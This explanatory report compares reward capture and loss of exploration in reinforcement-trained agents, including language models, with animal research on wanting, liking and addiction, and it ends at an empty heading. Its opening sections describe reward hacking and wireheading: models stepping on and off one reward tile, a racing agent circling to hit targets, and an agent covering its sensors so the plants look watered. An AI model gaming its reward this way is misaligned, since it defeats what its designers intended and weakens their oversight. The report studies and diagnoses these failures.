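# Reward capture and the collapse of exploration in reinforcement-trained agents

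## What would it mean for a trained agent to pursue reward compulsively?

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models to steer a boat around a small simulated track. The models settled into stepping on and off a single tile that gave a few points each time, and they kept doing this for the rest of the episode instead of completing laps.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the training process assigns a number called reward to what a system does and uses it to change what the system does next. These systems tend to repeat whatever has been rewarded and to stop trying other things. Much of this narrowing is ordinary learning, which training is supposed to produce. Some of it, though, outwardly resembles compulsion in people and animals, who keep pursuing one thing at the expense of better ones. Judging how close the resemblance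 is requires terms for describing what an agent does and criteria that ordinary learning would not meet.

### States, actions and value

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length survey, defines the standard terms. The agent is the part of the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything those actions affect. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

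The boat race is a convenient example because it is small. Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) designed it in *AI Safety Gridworlds* as one of a set of toy problems for studying unsafe behaviour. The layout printed in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) is a ring of eight cells around a central wall, with four blank corners and, between them, four tiles with arrows pointing clockwise. Entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow earns 3 points, and every move costs 1. An agent that starts in a corner and sails clockwise therefore alternates between a net gain of 2 points for moving onto an arrow and a loss of 1 for moving to the next corner.

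The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it. Most methods count later rewards for less than earlier ones, by multiplying each by a discount factor γ (gamma) once for every step of delay:

value = expected r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, where the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. If γ is zero, the agent considers only its next move. On the boat-race board, with γ at 0.9 and no time limit, a repeating reward sequence of 2, −1 gives a corner a value of about 5.8.

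Agents have to estimate such values from experience, and many do it using the prediction error, which is the reward and value an agent finds minus what it predicted. Suppose an agent values the corner at 4 and the arrow tile at 3. It moves from the corner onto the arrow, nets 2 points, and is now on a tile worth 3, or 2.7 after discounting. It predicted 4 and found 4.7, so the error is +0.7, and the learning rule raises the estimate for the corner by some fraction of that error.

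An agent can learn only about actions it tries, so it must divide its steps between exploiting (taking the action that looks best so far) and exploring (trying actions whose worth is still uncertain). One simple scheme picks a random action a fixed share of the time. Another, Boltzmann exploration, gives actions with higher estimated rewards a higher probability. At Murphy's settings, two actions with estimates of 4 and 6 get probabilities of 12% and 88%, while estimates of 1 and 9 leave the weaker action almost no chance. If the estimate of 1 came from a single unlucky try, the agent may never correct it.

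### How a language model learns from reward

A language model can already write when this kind of training begins, because it has first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. In the terms above, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. For mathematics and programming, a checker can determine the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. For open-ended writing, developers often train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, or have another language model grade each answer against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this grading as a way to extend training beyond tasks with one right answer.

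Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, updates the model by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, sampled eight answers per prompt. If two of the eight are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the right answers more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the comparison contributes nothing to the update. An approach that none of the eight answers used gets no score, however good it might have been.

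### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. For a single state it is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the actions and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. Take an agent with four possible moves. If each has a probability of 25%, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the most that four actions allow. If one move has 97% and each of the others 1%, the entropy is about 0.17. At zero the agent always does the same thing.

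The difference affects what the agent can still discover. In eight tries, the first policy has a 90% chance of using any given move at least once. The second has about an 8% chance of using any given one of its three rarely used moves, so a better option among them could go unnoticed for a long time.

For language models, Xu and colleagues average the entropy over all the tokens of an answer. They call it entropy collapse when this average falls early in training and continues towards zero, leaving the policy deterministic before it has explored enough. A fall alone proves little, since an agent that has found the best move should settle on it. High entropy also doesn't guarantee varied actions, since a model playing the boat race could word its reasoning in a hundred ways and still return to the same tile every time.

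### Reward capture and four tests for it

"Reward capture" is this report's working term for behaviour that narrows onto a reward-linked state and crowds out better alternatives. A reward-linked state is any state or object that occurred alongside reward in training, whether or not the designers intended it. Two related terms are already established. Reward hacking is exploiting a reward that fails to reflect what its designers meant. Wireheading is raising the reward signal by acting on the signal or its inputs. In another of the toy problems by Leike and colleagues, for example, a tomato-watering agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered.

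The closest published definition is in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018), which calls behaviour addictive when an agent compulsively pursues short-term reward at the expense of its own long-term total. This verbal definition is better than the inequalities the paper derives from it. The inequalities require that taking the "drug" leads to a state of lower value than the alternative does, but that the drug action itself has the higher value once its immediate reward is counted. If those values are accurate, the agent is right to take the drug as far as discounted reward goes, because the immediate gain outweighs the poorer future. The behaviour is a failure only if the agent's estimates are false, or if performance is scored by the undiscounted total, as it is in the game used in the paper.

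Four behavioural tests make the idea usable.

1. The preference test. The agent chooses the reward-linked state over options that score higher on the very reward it was trained on. A low score by the designers' private standard does not count.
2. The devaluation test. The agent goes on pursuing an outcome after someone has made it worthless. In the boat race, one would take the 3 points away from the tile that the agent has been using and leave the other three tiles as they were.
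3. The cost test. The agent goes on when pursuit becomes expensive, in a currency that its own reward includes. A fine for each step backwards would do: any fine at all makes the lap pay better than the loop, and the size of fine it takes to move the agent off its tile measures how strong the hold is.
4. The sampling test. The agent has stopped trying alternatives, so that no amount of further experience of its own kind would reveal a better one.

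An agent can meet some of these tests without being compulsive. Every policy that has finished learning meets the sampling test to some degree. An agent can also meet the devaluation test simply because it cannot detect the change. Once training stops, a policy is a fixed rule from situations to actions, and if nothing in the situation signals that the tile no longer gives reward, the rule will produce the same move as before. The prompts that Çağatan and Zhao used describe the board and the available moves but neither the goal nor the reward, so a model with frozen weights could not learn from them that anything had changed. Persistence is informative only if the agent has had a fair chance to detect the change, through further training or through what it observes, and the same holds for a new cost. The preference test provides the strongest evidence of the four because it alone requires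 that a better option was available. The case for compulsion is strongest when an agent meets that test and also persists through devaluation or rising cost.

The tests record which actions an agent takes and how often, which does not settle whether it feels anything. Here, "prefers" and "pursues" describe only that behavior. Even in animals, pursuit is a poor guide to pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the motivational pull of a reward or its cue, from liking, the pleasure reaction when the reward arrives, and either can occur without the other.

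### Three causes of the same behaviour

An agent may come to repeat one behavior for any of three reasons, and Çağatan and Zhao's experiments include a clear example of each. The researchers used GRPO to train open models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Convergence is a justified fall in entropy, because the policy has found what works best. In a task where the agent must cross a lava field to reach a goal, reward rose steadily through training at every size, and validation performance rose with it. The behavior of a model that now keeps to its route across the lava has narrowed, but nobody would call the model captured.

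An agent with a misspecified reward has also learned how to get reward, but for something other than what its designers intended. The best-known example is CoastRunners, a commercial boat-racing game that Clark and Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race. The learning algorithm had worked correctly because, as DeepMind (2020) explained in *Specification gaming*, the added reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

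The toy boat race belongs here too, although Çağatan and Zhao explain it differently. They call lap-completion the globally optimal policy and blame a failure of exploration, since the models never sampled a lap. Laps are optimal by the hidden score, which counts net progress around the track, but on the training reward they only tie with looping, which means stepping onto an arrow and back. Both policies gain 2 points on one move and lose 1 on the next, so no choice of discount can separate them, and either earns at most 25 over the 50 moves of an episode. (The paper's table gives a maximum of about 50, which fits the 100-move episodes of the original design.) This is consistent with the measured scores, which were about 22 for the larger looping models and about 24 for an untrained but stronger model that did sail laps. Even if these models had found the lap through exploration, they would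 have had little reason to prefer it. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) likewise reports that an ordinary small agent trained on this reward alone learns to loop.

Learner failure is a different kind of problem, in which the agent scores worse than an available alternative even on the reward it was trained on. Çağatan and Zhao saw it in a task where the agent must reach a goal on an island without walking into the water. Here the training reward matches the designers' aim. The smaller models nevertheless learned to head for the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal, which also ends the episode when entered. The agent loses a point for each step, so entering the water quickly scored better than wandering for a long time. GRPO reinforced this behavior because it rewards attempts that score better than the rest of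 their group. One training run of the 14-billion-parameter model found a much better policy and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but other runs of the same model did not.

Only the island agents meet the preference test. These experiments show no more than that the boat-race models meet the sampling test, since nobody devalued their tile or attached a penalty to it. The right fix also depends on the diagnosis. More exploration might have helped the island agents reach the goal, which their reward already favoured, but the boat race needs a different reward.

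## How did research on animals separate wanting from liking?

Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists assumed that animals pursue a reward because they enjoy it, so measuring pursuit would also measure pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls sharing this assumption until his own experiments on rats went against it.

### Rats that worked for a current

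The assumption owed much to an accidental discovery. James Olds was sending brief electrical pulses into a rat's brain through an implanted electrode when he noticed that the animal kept returning to where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). He and Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves, and reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

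Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that a rat in the test box pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour when pressing did nothing, and about five times an hour or less after that. When each press delivered an electrical pulse to the brain, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and it reached 7,000 with electrodes in the most effective places. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats will even choose the stimulation over food and water (*Dopamine and Beyond*).

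Olds at first suspected "some sort of compulsion" that arose only in a small box, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. On the first run of the first day, the rats averaged over 100 seconds. By the first run of the fourth day they took about 12 seconds, although they had received no current since the day before. He also ran an early test of what rats would endure for a reward, making them cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

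Pedal presses, maze times and grid crossings all measure how hard a rat will work for the current, but not how it reacts when the current arrives. Still, there was good reason to interpret the results as pleasure. The leading theory of the time held that hunger or pain drives an animal to act, and that whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. Olds's rats were working to add stimulation, which revived the older idea that animals act to gain pleasure as well as to escape pain. Olds himself wrote of "reward" or "pleasure" systems, and *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits him and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

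Later drug studies linked the effect to dopamine, a chemical some neurons use to signal others. The neuroscientist Roy Wise found that when a drug blocked dopamine, animals gradually stopped working for food, much as they do when the food stops coming. He concluded that the animals no longer enjoyed the food, and by the 1980s most of the field agreed.

### A measure that does not depend on pursuit

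Newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Rats react similarly, sticking out their tongues and licking their paws for sugar, and gaping and shaking their heads for bitter quinine. In the taste-reactivity test, a researcher runs a little liquid into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube and counts these movements on slow-motion video. The rat doesn't have to approach or choose anything, so the count doesn't depend on how hard it would work for the taste. The count is still indirect evidence of pleasure. It changes with hunger and learned aversions, as one would expect of pleasure, but it cannot establish what a rat feels.

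Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, applied the test to rats whose dopamine neurons they had destroyed with a toxin. Twelve of these rats never ate on their own during the study, and the researchers fed them liquid food by tube. Eight of the twelve had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large structure involved in movement and motivation. Three had lost over 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens, a smaller nearby structure central to research on reward. When sugar solution reached their mouths, the depleted rats made as many liking reactions as healthy rats, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one.

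One objection was that these reactions might be mere brainstem reflexes, which persist when the rest of the brain is disconnected. Such reflexes do not change with learning, so Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet taste, followed each time by an injection that made them ill. After three pairings, the rats switched from liking reactions to disgust, as healthy rats did. Evidently they could still judge a taste and learn to dislike it with almost no dopamine. The evidence from rats with the most complete dopamine loss is limited, though, because there were only three, and one still showed liking reactions after the pairings.

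Research on mice supports the same conclusion. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes mice engineered to lack dopamine. Given caffeine to get them moving, they learned where a maze held food, but they did not seek the food without dopamine. They showed what they had learned once a drug restored their dopamine.

### Raising pursuit, raising pleasure

If dopamine produced pleasure, more of it should make sugar more enjoyable. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this by using electrodes to stimulate rats' hypothalamus, in the region where Olds had recorded some of his highest rates of pressing. The rats ate avidly while the current was on, but they showed no more liking reactions to sweet tastes than before, and if anything showed more disgust.

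Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, has a more selective effect. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes an experiment in which rats had learned that a cue meant sugar. The researchers then measured how hard the rats would work for sugar while none was available. Amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens made them work harder, but only while the cue was present, so general restlessness does not explain the extra effort. The rats' liking reactions to sugar did not increase.

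Later human studies gave matching results. Berridge cites experiments in which lowering dopamine reduced people's ratings of how much they wanted more of a food or drug but not of how much they liked it, and raising dopamine with the drug L-dopa did not increase ratings of pleasure.

Liking has its own chemistry, which involves opioids. When researchers injected an opioid drug into a "hotspot" of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens of rats, liking reactions to sugar doubled or tripled. The hotspot takes up less than a tenth of the nucleus accumbens. Almost everywhere else in the structure, the same drug made rats eat more without liking the taste more, and in one small "coldspot" they ate more while liking it less. A second hotspot lies in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the first. When researchers blocked opioids there, an injection in the accumbens hotspot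 no longer raised liking, but the rats still ate more, so the extra eating did not depend on extra liking.

Not everyone accepts that dopamine makes rewards more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget* discusses evidence from John Salamone and others that dopamine changes how hard an animal will work for food, but not which food it prefers when no work is required. That explanation fits many results from moderate changes in dopamine. It less easily explains why rats starve with food within reach, since eating it would take very little effort.

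### When the cue becomes the target

Berridge and Robinson use "wanting" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. An animal can want something in their sense without having a goal in mind or expecting to enjoy it, and a cue can even draw the animal away from where the reward arrives.

Sign-tracking is the clearest example. A lever slides into a rat's cage, and shortly afterwards food drops into a tray elsewhere, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, learn to go to the tray when the lever appears. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, nibble and even bite it as if it were food. Berridge and colleagues emphasize that the lever predicts food equally well for both groups, so correct prediction cannot be what makes it attractive. Cues followed by food only half the time attract rats more strongly than cues that are always followed by food. A human parallel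 may be crack cocaine users who scrabble after white granules they know are not cocaine.

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, showed that a cue's attraction can also contradict everything the animal has learned about the cue's worth. They trained rats with one lever that was followed by a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth, another that was followed by a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and a third that was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

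The researchers then used injections to make the rats salt-deficient, a state none had experienced before. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the attraction had partly reversed, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

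Stored values cannot explain this. A learner that keeps a value for each cue and revises it by prediction error would have learned only from bad outcomes, so it would have avoided the lever until it tasted the salt again and found it good. But the rats also remembered which taste the lever predicted. Robinson and Berridge argue that the brain combines this memory with the body's present state when the cue appears. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* expresses this idea as a factor that rescales the cue's value. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings that fit this account. The activity of dopamine neurons fell below baseline when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, but when the rats were sodium-deficient, the neurons responded more strongly to salt than to sugar.

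Most of the rats also made liking reactions to the salt lever, so the experiment separates wanting from learned value but not from liking. The instant change may also depend on the rats seeing the cue. In earlier studies, rats that had to choose an action from memory did not work for salt until they had tasted it while salt-deficient.

### From rats to addiction

In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge combined their findings into the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction. Robinson had been studying sensitization, in which a drug's effect grows with repeated use. Repeated, intermittent doses of addictive drugs make the dopamine system of some individuals respond more strongly to the drug and its cues, and the change can last for years. If dopamine produces wanting, this change would make drug cues trigger ever stronger urges while pleasure stays level or falls. It would also explain why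 people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. On the old view that dopamine produces pleasure, the change made no sense as a cause of addiction, because a user who got more pleasure from each dose should need less of the drug.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Terry Robinson and Berridge conclude that the evidence since then supports the theory they proposed, and much of the human evidence comes from other groups. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both were placebos and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed more for the cocaine.

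The most striking cases come from Parkinson's disease, in which patients lose dopamine neurons. Some newer drugs act directly on dopamine receptors, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can turn into compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex. An existing tendency is an unlikely explanation, because unmedicated patients are less prone to addiction than other people. Some patients also take far more L-dopa than doctors prescribe, without liking it any more than other patients do. In these patients, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they said they wanted the drug, not with how much they liked it. Berridge notes that the urges typically decline when the dose is cut. The cases are therefore strong evidence that dopamine can drive pursuit, but weaker evidence for lasting sensitization, which should outlast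 the treatment.

The opposite imbalance may also exist. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) reviewed evidence that people with depression or schizophrenia often have impaired wanting and learning, while some aspects of their conscious liking are surprisingly intact.

### Rival explanations

In opponent-process theories of addiction, a drug first causes pleasure and then an unpleasant reaction, which grows stronger and longer with repeated use until people take the drug mainly for relief. This fits opioids and alcohol, which can cause severe withdrawal, better than it fits cocaine. Robinson and Berridge also point out that many people relapse long after withdrawal is over. *The Neurobiology of Addiction* gives the theory's partial answer, that cues a person associates with past abstinence can bring withdrawal symptoms back. Supporters also cite brain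 scans in which addicted people have fewer dopamine receptors of one type, though heavy drug use may have caused that loss rather than resulted from it.

Habit theorists emphasize repetition. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, describes the standard evidence. Early in learning, an animal stops working for a food after eating its fill, which devalues the food. After long practice, it keeps working even when full, because the situation now triggers the action directly. Robinson and Berridge reply that people with addictions often need considerable ingenuity to find money and a supplier, which is hard to do by habit. They add that persistence after devaluation could have other causes, such as excessive wanting, so the devaluation test alone cannot identify a habit.

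According to a third group of theories, the cause is weak self-control due to impairment of the frontal cortex. Robinson and Berridge accept that this impairment matters, but regard the urge itself as the primary problem.

Some researchers deny that addiction is compulsive and regard drug use as a choice like any other. Considerable evidence supports them. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who abuse drugs in their twenties stop unaided by their thirties or forties. People with addictions can also abstain temporarily in response to incentives or threats. Robinson and Berridge accept these points and defend a weaker notion, "motivational compulsion", for an urge that someone can resist many times but that eventually prevails, like a starving person's desire for food. The drawback of this definition is that compulsion differs from strong desire only in degree, and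 a single act of restraint can't show that an urge isn't compulsive. It is easier to measure how much an individual will give up for a reward than whether the pursuit is compulsive.

### Predictions for another kind of learner

If another kind of learner has separate counterparts of wanting and liking, researchers should be able to increase its pursuit of a reward without changing its response when the reward arrives, and to change that response without changing the pursuit. Testing this requires a measure of the response that doesn't depend on pursuit, such as the facial reactions used in rat studies.

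Sign-tracking suggests that a learner with something like wanting should sometimes approach a cue even when doing so brings the reward no closer. This should happen even if its predictions are as accurate as those of a learner that ignores the cue. An unreliable cue should also attract it more than a reliable one.

A test based on the salt experiment would change the learner's internal state, or whatever determines its needs. If the result carries over, the attraction of a familiar cue should change the first time the learner encounters it afterward, before any further training. If the theory of sensitization also carries over, repeated, intermittent reward should make the cue more attractive without making the reward better, and the effect should last through a long period without reward.

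Habit could explain some of this behavior, since a habitual learner also persists after the reward is devalued. Blocking the usual route to the reward would help distinguish habit from wanting. A habit ties one action to one situation, so a habitual learner should repeat the old action or stop, whereas a learner driven by wanting should look for another way to reach the reward.

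## Does a reinforcement learner have anything like wanting or liking?

Anyone with access to a reinforcement learner's code can read every number it computes, though it has no facial expressions to record. Four of those numbers are plausible counterparts of wanting or liking: the reward, the prediction error, the learned value of a state and the probability of an action.

The simplest way to match wanting and liking to quantities in a reinforcement learner comes from Rolls, who regards them as normally two stages of a single valuation. Suppose an offer has an even chance of bringing fruit juice worth 1. Before the outcome, its expected value of 0.5 sets the strength of the motivation. Once the juice arrives, its value of 1 is the pleasure. On this view, any agent that learns values already has both wanting and liking. But the case for separating the two rests on abnormal conditions, such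 as dopamine loss and sudden salt hunger, which this account must also explain.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Researchers compare these agents with animals largely because an algorithm turned out to match recordings from monkeys. In temporal-difference learning, an agent revises its value estimates after every step:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

V(present state) ← V(present state) + αδ

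Here δ (delta) is the prediction error, and the learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of that error used in the correction. The error of +0.7 on the boat-race board came from the same calculation.

Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes how researchers matched dopamine activity to the prediction error δ. In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz's team found that dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward, but not when a cue has predicted it. After training, the burst comes at the cue instead, and the neurons pause if the expected reward fails to arrive. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognized this pattern as δ. With a reward of 1 and no discounting, an untrained agent has an error of +1 when the reward arrives. A trained agent has an error of +1 at the cue, which it could not predict, then 0 when the reward arrives,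 or −1 if it doesn't.

The match is good but imperfect. The pause is much weaker than the burst, as Redish noted in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. The algorithm's error also moves back from the reward to the cue one step at a time, which experimenters had trouble observing until recently, according to Dayan (2022) in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*. Artificial stimulation provides better evidence that dopamine causes learning. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* reports that several experiments have shown that stimulating these neurons in rats can act as a teaching signal.

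Dopamine seems to drive learning and, if Berridge and Robinson are right, to make cues attractive, whereas an artificial agent's prediction error only has to drive learning.

### How far each number resembles wanting or liking

Reward resembles liking in that it comes with the outcome and does not depend on how hard the agent worked for it. But a rat's liking for a taste changes with hunger and illness, while most training set-ups give the same outcome the same reward every time.

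The size of the reward is also partly arbitrary. In *Qualia Optimization*, the computer scientist Philip Thomas imagines adding a constant to every reward an agent receives and subtracting it again wherever the algorithm uses the reward. The agent computes and behaves as before, yet anyone who measured its pleasure by its reward would have to conclude it had become happier. Without the subtraction, adding 2 points per step to the island task would have taught the agents to wander for as long as possible. The same can be done to the prediction error. This rules out treating a high reward as great pleasure, or a negative one as suffering. Comparisons within one agent are less affected, because adding a constant does not change which of two outcomes has the higher reward.

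Prediction error is an imperfect measure of liking, although pleasant surprises feel good. In Redish's example, a soda machine delivers exactly what you paid for, so the error is zero and you have nothing to learn, but you still enjoy the soda. Human ratings suggest that feelings depend on more than one quantity. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), 101 people repeatedly chose between two images that paid or cost them money, saw what each image would have brought, and rated how they felt. Their ratings depended on the reward, how it compared with expectations, and how it compared with the outcome of the other image. These ratings described general mood, which is different from a reaction to a taste.

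Learned value is the usual candidate for wanting. It attaches to cues, guides choices and can remain high even when the outcome is no longer enjoyable. Redish therefore considered it closer to wanting than to liking, following an earlier proposal by Samuel McClure and colleagues. They proposed that an agent needs dopamine to acquire wanting, because values cannot form without the error signal it carries, but that dopamine does not itself encode wanting.

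The animal evidence only partly fits this, because learned value alone does not explain why unreliable cues attract animals more strongly, why sign-trackers and goal-trackers differ, or why the salt lever suddenly becomes attractive.

Action probability is the closest of the four to behaviour. It measures what the agent is disposed to do, so it cannot separate wanting from habit. Choice and effort can also rank rewards differently. Redish describes rats that would press a lever more times for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin, but reliably chose saccharin when they could have either.

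Many agents do not have all four numbers. GRPO uses group averages instead of learned values, so the model it trains only needs to contain action probabilities. An agent that learns action values, such as the DQN (deep Q-network) systems that play video games, estimates the future reward for each available move. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin likens these estimates to feelings of motivation rather than to pleasure or displeasure, because they are the end product of evaluating an action and the system does not go on to reason with them.

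### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

If learned value is something like wanting, a fault in the learning process could produce excessive wanting. Redish built a model of addiction on this idea in 2004. Ordinary learning stops when predictions are accurate, because the error falls to zero. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, so Redish assumed that they add an error of their own that no prediction can remove:

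δ = max(γ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D)

R is the drug's ordinary reward and D is the extra dopamine surge. The "max" means the error can never fall below D, however high the agent's expectations are.

Redish's simulations used a reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. In the simplest case, a single state leads to the reward and then the episode ends, with no discounting and a learning rate of 0.1. On the first visit, the ordinary reward produces an error of 1, and the value of the state rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second visit, the error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. The drug's first error is almost the same, at 1.025. The value of the drug state passes 1 after 36 visits, and from then on every visit adds 0.025 × 0.1, or 0.0025.

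| Visits | Value with ordinary reward | Value with drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

After about 440 visits, the drug's value exceeds that of an ordinary reward twice as large. The floor on the error causes this. If D were instead added to the reward, the value would settle at 1.025 and the drug would be a slightly better reward.

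An agent with these values meets the preference test because it eventually turns down larger rewards for a smaller one. In Redish's simulations, rising costs also reduced choices of the drug only about half as steeply as choices of an ordinary reward. The pattern resembles incentive sensitization, in which wanting grows while liking stays level. Here, though, the drug's effect on dopamine stays the same, and wanting grows because the same small surge keeps accumulating. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain rise without limit. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, values stayed finite and the simulated agents behaved similarly.

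### What happened to the model's predictions

An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone later presented with the light before the food. This effect, called blocking, occurs because the light already predicts the food, which leaves no error to learn from. One prediction was that if a drug always produces an error, animals given the drug instead of food should learn about the tone anyway.

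Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found the ordinary blocking effect with cocaine, contrary to Redish's model. An experiment by Marks and colleagues in 2010 contradicted the model in a different way. Rats learned that two levers gave equal doses of cocaine, and then had only one of them, which now gave smaller doses. In Redish's model, the value of that lever should have kept rising with every dose, but the results did not fit.

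Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine was a poor test. Cocaine keeps dopamine from being cleared away but tends to quiet the neurons, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts that are supposed to carry the error. They trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine, then measured the share of lever presses that went to the lever that switched on the second cue. A share of 0.5 would mean no preference. With food, the share was 0.59 for rats that already had a predictive cue and 0.69 for those that did not, which is the usual blocking effect. With nicotine, the shares were 0.57 and 0.55.

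Redish's 2021 chapter treats this study as support for his model, at least in a susceptible minority. The support is thin because neither nicotine group showed reliable learning about the second cue, and without that learning the study can't show that blocking was absent. The clearest sign of unblocked learning came from the seven rats that responded most to the first nicotine cue. Their share for the second cue was 0.74. Another of Redish's predictions has better support. Trained rats show a dopamine surge at the drug cue and another at the drug itself, though Aragona and colleagues found the two in different parts of the nucleus accumbens.

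*Disordered gambling* objects that the model makes addictive drugs a special case, since only they force the error upwards, yet people also become addicted to gambling. This objection matters more for artificial agents, because nothing forces the error upwards in a standard reinforcement learner unless someone builds that in, as Behzadan and colleagues did when they adapted Redish's ideas to the game Snake. In 2007 Redish and colleagues modelled gambling without a drug. Their simulated agents learned from wins in the usual way but took losses as evidence that they were now in a different kind of situation, so the losses never reduced the value of the bet that had once won. Any agent that sorts its experience into categories could in principle make this mistake.

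### Wanting that changes with the body

The salt experiment requires a different change to the model. Berridge credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with proposing in the 1980s that the body's current state changes how strongly a cue attracts an animal. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, expresses this idea mathematically. It leaves the learned value V unchanged and adds a factor κ (kappa) for the current state, which applies whenever the animal meets the cue. When κ is 1, the cue's attraction stays the same. Hunger or a sensitized dopamine system raises κ and strengthens the attraction, while fullness lowers κ and weakens it.

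Multiplying V by κ works for food but fails for salt. In the paper's simulation, a cue for very strong salt ends up with a value near −1.3. Multiplying by a κ of 5 gives −6.5, which would make a salt-starved rat flee the lever faster than before. The researchers therefore allowed a second version that adds the logarithm of κ, about 1.6 in this case, which raises the value to roughly +0.3 in one step.

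They also looked for this adjustment in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that receives much of the reward circuit's output. Rats learned to associate one tone with sugar and another with intense salt, and neurons there fired strongly only to the sugar tone. After injections made the rats salt-deficient, the neurons fired at least as much to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted any salt in that state. In another experiment, two cues in succession preceded sugar. Prediction error should be greatest at the first cue, which is the earliest sign of sugar, and pleasure should be greatest at the sugar itself. Amphetamine and earlier sensitization to it mainly increased the neurons' response to the second cue, which was also when the rats approached the sugar dish most often.

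The recordings support the model, but the researchers choose between multiplying and adding according to the case, and the equations don't determine how large κ should be. Each appetite also has its own κ, which affects only the cues for that appetite, so an artificial agent would need to store which outcome a cue predicts as well as the cue's value.

### Liking as a loan against later reward

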